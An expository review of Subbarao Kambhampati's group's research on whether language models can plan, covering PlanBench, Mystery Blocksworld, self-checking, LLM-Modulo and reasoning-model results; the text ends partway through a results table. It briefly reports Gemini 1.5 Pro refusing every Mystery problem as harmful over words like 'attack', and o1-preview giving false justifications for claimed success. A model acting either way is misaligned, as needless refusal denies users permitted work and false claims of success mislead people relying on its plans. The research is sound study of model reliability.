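# Subbarao Kambhampati on whether language models can plan, 2022 to 2026

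## Planning problems and the argument that language models only retrieve

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs that work out sequences of actions. In his curriculum vitae, Kambhampati (2024) lists planning papers from 1986 onward and a term as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 2016 to 2018. Since the summer of 2022, he and his students have been testing whether large language models (LLMs) can plan. An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

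Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. LLMs can still help other systems plan, they argue, by proposing candidate plans and supplying rough knowledge about a domain, provided that separate programs check the results. They think researchers who use LLMs only to translate problems into formal notation are too pessimistic about what LLMs can do.

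Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "plan" means. Kambhampati uses the word in his field's sense, which is stricter than the everyday one.

### What counts as a plan

The simplest problems in the field are classical planning problems, in which the planner knows everything about the starting situation and the outcome of every action is certain. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the group's benchmark, defines such a problem by its domain, initial state and goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "block B is clear". Each action *a* has preconditions, prec(*a*), which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true, add(*a*), and others false, del(*a*). The action is possible in state *s* if prec(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A valid plan is a sequence of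 actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing every goal fact.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For example, the action of putting down a block has one precondition, that the hand is holding the block. The action adds the facts that the block is on the table, that nothing is on top of it, and that the hand is empty, and it removes the fact that the hand is holding the block. A short program can check any proposed plan by going through the steps, testing each precondition and updating the facts, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

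Knowing a lot about planning is not enough to produce a valid plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowing which actions exist and what they do from ordering those actions so that none interferes with another. They say LLMs are better at the first and very bad at the second. Their usual example is a wedding plan. A model can list a venue, a caterer and invitations, and the list will look fine because the couple will resolve any conflicts themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) points to people who bought machine-written travel guidebooks and discovered the conflicts while travelling.

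Smith, Frank and Jónsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, describe planning research as dealing with cascading choices of action, and scheduling research as dealing with much larger problems where there is little choice of action but the ordering is hard. Arranging ten meetings in a week is scheduling, since the meetings are given. The difference matters when interpreting test results because, as Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, several benchmarks with "planning" in their names (trips, calendars) mostly test scheduling. They add that scheduling is NP-hard while classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so planning is generally believed to be the harder problem in general.

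### Three blocks in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy domain. A hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it. Early planners that tackled one goal at a time could not solve it. If a planner puts A on B first, it must take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both. The two goals interact, so a planner has to handle them together. Kambhampati's tutorial slides, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), use three-block stacking as the example of a simple problem on which LLMs fail.

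The shortest plan has six steps. The table shows it in ordinary words and in the words of Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld in which Valmeekam and colleagues renamed the actions and facts.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | What must hold first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | C is on A and clear; hand empty |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | Hand holds C |
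| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | B is on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | Hand holds B; C is clear |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | A is on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | Hand holds A; B is clear |

The facts change names too. A clear block becomes a "province", a block on the table a "planet", an empty hand "harmony" and a held block "pain". A block on top of another "craves" it, so the goal is now that A craves B and B craves C. The prompt gives all the rules in the new words, so it contains everything needed to solve the problem.

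Renaming the terms in a planning problem doesn't affect a symbolic planner, as long as the renaming is consistent. The planner treats "on" and "craves" as arbitrary labels and only checks whether the label in a precondition matches a label in the current state. The same actions still connect the same states, so the search runs as before. Valmeekam and colleagues ran the planner Fast Downward on 600 problems in each vocabulary, and it solved all of them, averaging 0.12 seconds per problem in both. Drew McDermott had already put renamed domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the entrants weren't relying on knowledge of particular domains.

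If a model's score collapses under renaming, the score must have depended on the words, whereas the score of a method that used only the stated rules would not. GPT-4's score did collapse, from about a third of the problems to a few percent or less. This is good evidence that it wasn't running anything like a planner's search, but weaker evidence about what it was doing instead. "Attack" and "feast" have meanings unrelated to blocks, which could mislead a system attempting to apply the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues addressed this by also trying random strings of letters and digits as names, with equally poor results, though long random strings add a difficulty of their own. People seem able to solve the renamed problems, at least with an incentive. In a small preliminary study that Kambhampati reports, five volunteers each tried one Mystery problem for $10, plus $15 for a correct plan,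 and all five solved it.

### The retrieval argument

Kambhampati argues that such failures occur because LLMs only retrieve. Communications of the ACM published the first version of his essay on its blog in September 2023. The revised version came out in March 2024, with a version in the Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences. PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue* misdates it to March 2025, which wrongly implies that it assesses later models than the GPT-3 to GPT-4 line it discusses.

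An LLM is trained to predict the *n*th token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it, so Kambhampati calls it an n-gram model on steroids, after the old statistical models that predicted the next word from the few words before it. By his count, GPT-3.5 is roughly a 3001-gram model. He describes what LLMs do as approximate retrieval, because they rebuild a likely continuation word by word, while a database returns exactly what was stored in it. An LLM isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a text it has seen, and he attributes both the creativity and the fabrications of LLMs to this mixing and matching.

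In the position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues also argue from the time an LLM takes to answer. An LLM takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question. Their example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a search will eventually confirm a theorem that does follow but may run forever on one that doesn't. The LLM will answer as quickly as it answers any other question, so they conclude that it cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own.

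Kambhampati sums up his view using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He places planning in System 2 and describes an LLM as a giant external System 1, with a memory that covers most of what people have written and no guarantee that its output is true.

Kambhampati argues that many people think they have seen LLMs plan partly because nobody knows what is in the training data. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have revealed how a candidate reasons but now mostly reveals who has practised on lists of interview questions. In the slides, he adds that the web holds conclusions as well as the facts behind them, so a model can retrieve a conclusion and appear to have drawn it. He also gives an example of a shortcut that needs no memorized answers.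 In the logic puzzles called 3-SAT, the task is to say whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. For random puzzles of this kind, whether a solution exists depends very sharply on the ratio of clauses to variables. He thinks a learner trained on a vast number of them would be more likely to pick up on the ratio than to discover a procedure for solving them.

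Kambhampati does not take gains from fine-tuning (further training on examples of one task) as evidence that a model can plan. If a model improves after seeing thousands of solved Blocksworld problems, he says, somebody has compiled deliberate reasoning (System 2) into fast recall from memory (System 1).

Kambhampati also argues that when someone who knows the right answer keeps prompting an LLM until the plan comes out right, the model is guessing and the human is steering it. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to unintended cues from its questioners. The 2023 version of the essay called this practice "chain of thought prompting". The 2024 version sensibly dropped the label, because the term normally covers any prompt that gets a model to write out intermediate steps, whether or not a human corrects it. He also doesn't accept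 that a model could do the steering itself by criticizing its own drafts. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one for an algorithm that really does either, but he sees no reason why that should help a system that retrieves its criticisms the same way it retrieves its plans.

### How much of it follows from the way the models work

The argument about time is the part that depends most directly on the architecture, and it holds for a single token. A model that replies "yes" to the theorem question in one token has not searched for a proof. LLMs are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth and finite precision, answering without intermediate text, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that very shallow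 parallel circuits can solve.

But models write more than one token, and each one becomes input for the next. The same paper proves that with *T* intermediate steps, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the added power depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. Logarithmic growth adds very little, while polynomial growth lets transformers solve, under their assumptions, exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by using its own text to keep track of the machine's state and tape.

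Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, which says that step-by-step prompts or training data change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is fair, but it limits their argument to one way of using a transformer, so the argument can't show that transformers in general are unable to plan. The proofs establish that some setting of the network's weights would carry out the computation, but training on web text may never arrive at that setting, so they don't show that LLMs do plan.

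The general difficulty of planning doesn't explain failures on three blocks. Kambhampati himself mentions an easy recipe for Blocksworld, which is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, and in the three-block example it is the same six steps listed in the table. Following the recipe requires keeping careful track of where the blocks are but no search, so an LLM could succeed without being able to search. An LLM that fails here lacks something more basic than that ability.

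The step from next-token training to "only retrieval" is an empirical bet. Training determines which outputs get rewarded, but not what procedure the network uses to produce them. To predict the next line of a valid plan, the network could match the problem to similar ones or keep track of where the blocks are. The 3-SAT example rests on a reasonable guess that learners find the shortcut first, but what they find could differ between tasks and training sets. Kambhampati carefully writes that nothing in the training "would seem to suggest" principled reasoning. This leaves it to those who disagree to show that models reason, but it doesn't prove that models only retrieve.

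Later theoretical work is hard to reconcile with the claim that next-token predictors can only retrieve their verdicts on plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies a large class of classical planning domains in which transformers can provably learn to verify long plans, and its experiments support this. The result concerns what transformers can learn, so it leaves open whether a general-purpose LLM has learned to verify plans, let alone find them.

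The claim that language models only retrieve also risks being unfalsifiable. If success on familiar problems is explained as memory, and success after fine-tuning as memory compiled by the fine-tuning, a high score can't count against the claim. Renaming the terms in a problem makes the claim testable. An LLM would provide evidence against it by keeping its accuracy on names invented after its training, and on plans much longer than its examples, with no human hints and no outside checker. Even a moderate score under those conditions would suggest that models do more than retrieve.

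Kambhampati claims that LLMs merely retrieve and also that they come without guarantees. In 2023 he asked whether LLMs "can actually do reasoning", and in 2024 the phrase became "principled reasoning". He does not count a shortcut as reasoning unless the system can also establish from first principles that its hunch is correct, which is a much stricter standard. Tests can decide whether LLMs merely retrieve, but they cannot refute the claim about guarantees, because an LLM could solve 99 percent of fresh problems and still offer no guarantee about the next one.

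### Reasoning models

All of this concerned LLMs with no extra training to reason before answering. A reasoning model, or "large reasoning model" (LRM) in the group's papers, has had further training to write a long stretch of text before its answer. When OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues called it an approximate reasoner, in contrast to the approximate retrievers that came before. OpenAI kept the details private, so the researchers had to guess how it worked. They supposed that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had taught o1 which steps in a chain of thought tend to help, much as AlphaGo learned which Go moves to play. They also supposed that o1 did extra computation on each prompt when answering.

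An ordinary LLM's running time depends only on how much it writes, not on how hard the problem is. A reasoning model varies how much computation it does with the question, so the argument about time no longer applies. Kambhampati's group found that o1 solved far more renamed problems than any ordinary LLM had, though not reliably. Since 2025, Kambhampati has disputed the usual explanation of why reasoning models succeed.

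## Tests of ordinary language models, 2022 to 2024, and the case for outside checkers

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues published the group's first tests in June 2022, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. They gave GPT-3 seven kinds of task about stacking blocks, and it did badly. Most reasoning tests at the time used school maths problems or common-sense quizzes, which the group thought were too shallow to support the claims people were making about LLMs.

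### How PlanBench sets and marks a problem

By 2023 this test had grown into PlanBench, with about 26,250 prompts. The group had added an eighth task, versions of the problems with changed names, and a second domain, Logistics, in which trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities. To add another domain, a researcher supplies a PDDL description of its actions, a program that generates random problems, and templates that turn each fact and action into an English sentence. A planner then works out the correct answers.

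Each prompt starts with the actions and the rules, then usually shows one solved problem, and ends with a new one. The model writes one action per line, and a program translates the lines back into PDDL and passes them to VAL, a standard plan validator. A plan can pass even if a shorter one would work. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4's plan counted as correct although it used six actions where four would have been enough. A response with no readable plan counts as wrong, whereas the 2022 version left such responses out of the count.

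The table gives Blocksworld scores for GPT-4 and for InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Produce the cheapest plan | 33% | 5.8% |
| Say whether a given plan works and, if not, why | 58.6% | 12% |
| Give the state that results from a series of actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
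| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Apply the pattern behind an example plan to a new problem | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 65.3% | 17% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goals in a new order | 76.8% | 77.8% |

The fourth task needs no search, because the model only has to apply the effects of each action in turn. GPT-4 still got the final state right less than a third of the time. A model that loses track of the blocks can't tell which actions are possible, so this weakness alone could explain many of the bad plans. On the last task, the model can copy the plan from the prompt, but GPT-4 did no better than its much weaker predecessor.

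These uneven scores suggest that planning isn't a single ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) supports this with a statistical analysis of a later benchmark, ACPBench Hard. Separate abilities explained the models' right and wrong answers better than one general ability did.

### Scores from GPT-3 to mid-2024

In their longer 2023 study of plan generation, Valmeekam and colleagues compared successive OpenAI models. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. GPT-4 solved only 14 percent of the Logistics problems, and 12.5 percent of the Blocksworld problems when the prompt used PDDL instead of English. The study's headline figure for GPT-4, an average of about 12 percent, is lower than each of these GPT-4 results because it includes the renamed problems, of which GPT-4 solved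 almost none.

The group also gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them (78 percent) found a valid plan. People did much better than GPT-4, but about a fifth of them failed a task the group describes as easy for humans.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 other solved Blocksworld problems raised its score from 6 to 122 out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues call this a limited effect, which is a fair description of the final score but not of the improvement. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues also reported gains from fine-tuning on optimal plans and from putting many solved examples in the prompt.

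One of the group's own analyses fits poorly with its explanation that LLMs know the actions but can't combine them without conflicts. The researchers rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under much easier rules, in which every action is always possible and no action makes a fact false. Steps can't interfere with each other under these rules, so a plan succeeds if it includes an action that achieves each goal fact that isn't already true. About 39 percent of the plans still failed, which means they must have left out a necessary step.

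By mid-2024, newer models had nearly doubled GPT-4's score on the ordinary problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested ten LLMs on the same 600 problems. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B scored highest at 62.6 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 59.3 percent, while GPT-4o reached only 35.5 percent. On Mystery Blocksworld, the best score was still GPT-4's 4.3 percent. Giving the models a solved example didn't reliably improve their scores. LLaMA 3.1 405B scored 62.6 percent on the ordinary problems without one and 47.3 percent with one.

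This is what we would expect if the retrieval argument is right, since more and better training data should help most with familiar words. Outside planning research, "LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux", a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, used the results in forecasting AI progress. If LLMs can't handle problems unlike those in their training data, making them bigger may not lead to general AI, which could then take longer to arrive.

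All of these models are now long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* still describes LLMs as brittle on planning benchmarks, but the studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025.

### Is the renaming fair?

An obvious objection is that Mystery Blocksworld is unfair to LLMs. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) list replies they often hear to negative results in general, including that an ordinary person would also fail with no context or training, and that no good prompt engineer would ask the question that way.

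The strange words had effects of their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the Mystery problems on the grounds that doing so could be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the objection with a prompt that told GPT-4 what each strange word meant in terms of blocks. The prompt suggested solving the problem in those terms, then translating the plan back. LLMs are good at translation, and GPT-4 could solve about 35 percent of the problems in ordinary words. It should have scored somewhere near that if it could combine the two skills, but it scored 10 percent.

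So the unfamiliar words can't be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-4. The test is still harder than the original, because the model has to plan and also translate twice. People probably also find blocks easier to keep track of than provinces that crave each other.

### Worked examples

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether the models might have failed because nobody had told them how to solve the problems. It used about the easiest Blocksworld problems possible. Every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The examples in the prompts used towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems used up to 20.

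The researchers compared advice that applies to almost any problem with advice that applies to only a few. The table shows results on 261 of these problems.

| Advice in the prompt | Where it applies | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any problem | 5.0% | 21% | 10.3% |
| Write out the state before and after each action | Any PDDL problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
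| Put all blocks on the table, then build | Any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Build one tower from blocks on the table | Only problems like these | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

In tests by Stechly and colleagues, worked examples that applied to any Blocksworld problem helped GPT-4 almost as much as narrower ones did, and they helped Claude more. Only the advice that was not specific to Blocksworld failed to help. These results are more favorable to the models than the paper's conclusion that worked examples help only when they are extremely specific.

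The better evidence for their view is that accuracy fell sharply for every prompt once the towers were more than a few blocks taller than those in the examples. The method is the same at any height, so a model that had learned it should have done much better on taller towers.

GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern when it had to join the last letters of a list of words or simplify a long arithmetic expression. It did much better at tracking whether a coin was heads or tails, with accuracy above 90 percent up to about 30 flips. Examples containing incorrect reasoning worked nearly as well as correct ones. Accuracy was 96.8 percent with incorrect examples and 98.9 percent with correct ones on the coins, and 48.2 and 51.1 percent on the letters. This suggests that the model relied on the form of the examples more than their logic.

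On the arithmetic, the researchers ruled out an accumulation of small errors because GPT-4 Turbo got all 118 possible single-digit steps right when they asked for each one separately. That conclusion seems premature, because in a long expression the model also has to find the next step and copy everything else correctly, and it could make mistakes there.

### Letting the model check its own answers

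Many researchers hoped that LLMs could find and fix their own mistakes, but Kambhampati doubted that they could. In the self-verification study, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four sets. Besides the two versions of Blocksworld, they used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours. A program can check answers to all of these problems with certainty.

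GPT-4 proposed an answer, and the researchers used a separate prompt to have it judge and criticize that answer. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, it tried again with the earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's judgment with a sound verifier, meaning a program that accepts only correct answers. Finally, they removed the criticism and repeated only the original question until the verifier accepted an answer.

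| Problems | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier names first error | Question repeated up to 15 times, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking did the most damage in the colouring and Mystery problems, because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. It was more accurate in ordinary Blocksworld, where it rejected about 15 percent of the correct plans and accepted about 19 percent of the wrong ones, and its score rose from 40 to 55 percent. The group claims without qualification in its position paper that LLMs can't improve their plans by criticizing them. The Blocksworld result contradicts that claim, although the sound verifier helped far more.

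Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of the criticism hardly matters, because repeating the question worked about as well as explaining the error. This is roughly true of the other problems but not of Blocksworld, where naming the first error brought the score to 87 percent, compared with 60 percent when the verifier only reported that the plan was wrong.

Extra guesses also have limits. GPT-4 solved 68 percent of Blocksworld problems with 15 tries each, and 72 percent with 25. If it had a 40 percent chance on every problem, 15 independent tries would have solved over 99.9 percent of them (1 − 0.6¹⁵). GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on many of the remaining problems, and a verifier can't help if no correct plan turns up.

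### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues turned these findings into a design for planning systems, which they call LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

1. The LLM reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which can also be LLMs, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. A bank of critics examines the plan. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether every action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be LLMs.
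4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system outputs it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, sometimes nudging the LLM toward a different kind of plan.
5. The LLM tries again, until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

People stay out of the loop, so nobody can unknowingly steer the model toward the answer. An expert helps write the critics' rules once per domain, often starting from an LLM's draft. The user may also help once per problem by filling in details missing from the request.

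If the hard critics together accept only correct plans, the system never outputs a wrong one, however bad the LLM is. But it may run out of rounds without outputting a plan, either because the LLM never proposes a correct one or because the problem has no solution. The design doesn't supply a sound verifier for problems that lack one. Even VAL checks a plan only against the rules it is given, so a plan can pass and still fail in practice if the rules leave something out.

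The 2023 study had already tried a simple version on problems that GPT-4 had failed on its first try, with VAL criticizing its plans for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems (82 percent) and 35 of 50 Logistics problems (70 percent), but only 5 of 50 Mystery problems. Including the roughly one-third of Blocksworld problems that it solved immediately would raise that total to about 88 percent, so the position paper's statement that performance "improves to 82%" understates the result.

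Travel planning was harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo's best previous score on the benchmark was 0.7 percent, and the loop improved results about sixfold, which would still leave the vast majority of trips unplanned. Valmeekam and colleagues later found that o1 also did better in the loop than alone.

A model's draft can also shorten the search for a planner that would find a correct plan anyway. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's drafts to LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps with the drafts, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and about 20 from a random one. In Logistics, it needed 51 with the drafts and 78 from an empty plan. The Mystery drafts saved no steps. In a test with human planners, 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggestions were not measurably more accurate or faster than 49 who didn't.

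Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can use orders of magnitude less computation than an LLM on problems the planner can handle. They argue for using LLM-Modulo on messier problems that are hard to write in a planner's language. For these, it may be easier to assemble several critics, each checking one requirement, than to build a planner that handles every requirement.

### Showing the model how to search

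Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, argue that this pessimism about LLMs planning alone "may be premature". Their worked examples show a search, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, whereas typical examples go straight to the solution. The examples also restate where the blocks are along the way and number each position, so the model can go back to one without working it out again.

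With these examples, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems, up from 35 percent with ordinary worked examples, and 80 percent of Logistics problems, up from 14 percent. LLaMA 3.1 405B went from 25 to 77 percent on Blocksworld. Restating the positions probably mattered, since GPT-4 reached only 45 percent with a version of the prompt that left this out. But restating them can't be enough by itself, because Kambhampati's group had also tried prompts that wrote out every state, with little effect.

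This is good evidence that the earlier scores underestimated what LLMs could do with the right prompt. It's weaker evidence for Sel and colleagues' other claim, that the prompt beats LLM-Modulo. Their figures for GPT-4 in the loop, 82 and 70 percent, match those that Kambhampati's group got on problems GPT-4 had already failed. If these are the same results, the comparison is unfair to the loop. It is also odd that Claude scored 19 percent in the loop but 43 percent with ordinary worked examples, because a sound verifier accepts any correct first draft. Differences in the prompts or trouble reading Claude's plans might explain the gap.

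The new prompt uses only about a third as many tokens per Blocksworld problem. But the main results don't include Mystery Blocksworld, so they don't show whether the method still works when the terms are renamed. GPT-4 also gets 18 percent of its plans wrong, so the user still needs a verifier to find out which ones.

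## Tests of o1 and later reasoning models on planning

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, along with a smaller, cheaper model, o1-mini. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested both on their usual 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

| Problems | Best ordinary LLM | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1-preview's average time |
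|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 19.1% | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld with random strings as names | 0% | not tested | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

Fast Downward again solved every problem, in about a quarter of a second each.

The Mystery vocabulary had been public for some time, so o1 might have seen it in training. The group therefore used random strings as new names, and o1-preview still solved more than a third of the problems. It can't have memorized names that didn't exist before the test, so it must have worked at least partly from the rules in the prompt. It may also have matched those rules to Blocksworld.

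### Where o1 failed

The group then tested o1-preview on 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. These problems used the ordinary names, but its score dropped to 23.6 percent, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

A constant error rate per step would not explain such a steep fall in o1-preview's accuracy. Even if all 600 small problems had needed only two steps, a score of 97.8 percent on them would imply a score of about 64 percent on 40-step plans (0.978²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The figure would be higher if some of the small problems had needed more steps.

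Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview's hidden reasoning stopped getting longer as the problems got harder, and they thought a cap on how much it could write before answering might be lowering its scores. The prompts also changed, from English for the small problems to PDDL for the large ones, and GPT-4 had done much worse with PDDL. Plan length clearly mattered, but the possible cap and the change in prompts make the comparison with 97.8 percent less reliable than it looks.

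The researchers also tested o1-preview on 100 small problems they had made impossible by adding a contradictory goal, such as C on D when D already had to be on C. It correctly identified 27 percent of them as impossible. For 19 percent it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54 percent it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. When the problems used random names, it recognised only 16 percent of the impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5 percent of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier LLMs had almost never called a problem impossible, so 27 percent was an improvement.

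Some of o1-preview's wrong answers came with strange justifications, and the group joked that the model had gone from hallucinating to "gaslighting". One justification for claiming success was that a goal fact had been true partway through the plan. Another was that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C.

o1-preview was also expensive. OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, so 100 problems cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The group spent $1,897.55 in under a week. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost.

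A separate pilot study at the University of Texas, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), came to similar conclusions. o1-preview followed task rules better than GPT-4, but its plans contained redundant steps, and it struggled with abstract or spatially complex tasks.

### What the group conceded

Kambhampati's group had called earlier LLMs "approximate retrievers", but it called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". This was a substantial concession after two years of explaining planning scores as retrieval.

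Treating o1 as a new kind of system was also convenient, because it left untouched the older claim that LLMs can't plan. The paper's title begins "LLMs Still Can't Plan". The group did not accept that o1's gains were general or robust. It also objected to using o1 where mistakes are dangerous, because the model still produced wrong plans with confidence and gave no guarantee that any plan was correct.

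### o1 in a checking loop

In October 2024, the group published a longer paper in which it put o1 in the kind of loop it had built for ordinary LLMs, a setup it called LRM-Modulo. The score on the large Blocksworld problems rose from about 24 percent to 98.2 percent.

Repeated tries had barely helped GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld, because it rarely produced a correct plan. But o1-preview could evidently solve nearly every large Blocksworld problem if someone pointed out its errors. Its failures on long plans look more like slips than a lack of ability.

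The loop helped less in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. o1-preview solved 12.7 percent of these problems alone and 43.6 percent in the loop. Each extra try also requires another o1 answer, which costs roughly 42 cents if the Blocksworld average is a guide.

Atharva Gundawar, a member of Kambhampati's group, found that o1 did poorly on TravelPlanner and Natural Plan, two scheduling benchmarks built around trips and appointments. Scheduling is easier than planning in complexity theory, so the theory can't be used to predict which tasks a reasoning model will do poorly on.

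The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), adds the argument that other ways of using more computation on each answer can match o1 for the same money. One o1-preview answer cost as much as about 23 answers from GPT-4, or more than 90 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the argument is hard to extend to the renamed problems, because GPT-4 gained little there from repeated tries.

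The journal version also covers R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) report in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that R1 scored 97 percent on Blocksworld and 42.6 percent on Mystery Blocksworld. These scores are a little below o1-preview's, but R1 cost $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's cost and close to GPT-4's.

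R1 also weakened the distinction the group had drawn in 2024 between ordinary LLMs and reasoning models. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, had described how it trained its model. R1 had the same architecture as an ordinary LLM and produced text in the same way, differing only in its training. Kambhampati and colleagues now preferred to call reasoning models "better generators", meaning that more of their guesses are correct. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether such models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

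### Competition problems with hundreds of blocks

The strongest evidence on this question comes from outside Kambhampati's group. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested ten systems on problems far larger than PlanBench's. They released their first results in November 2025 and added newer models in a 2026 revision.

The test used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, an elevator domain called Miconic, and Rovers, in which planetary vehicles collect samples and take pictures. Each domain had 45 newly generated problems, 360 in total. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model got the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked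 the plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

The researchers also ran a scrambled version in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
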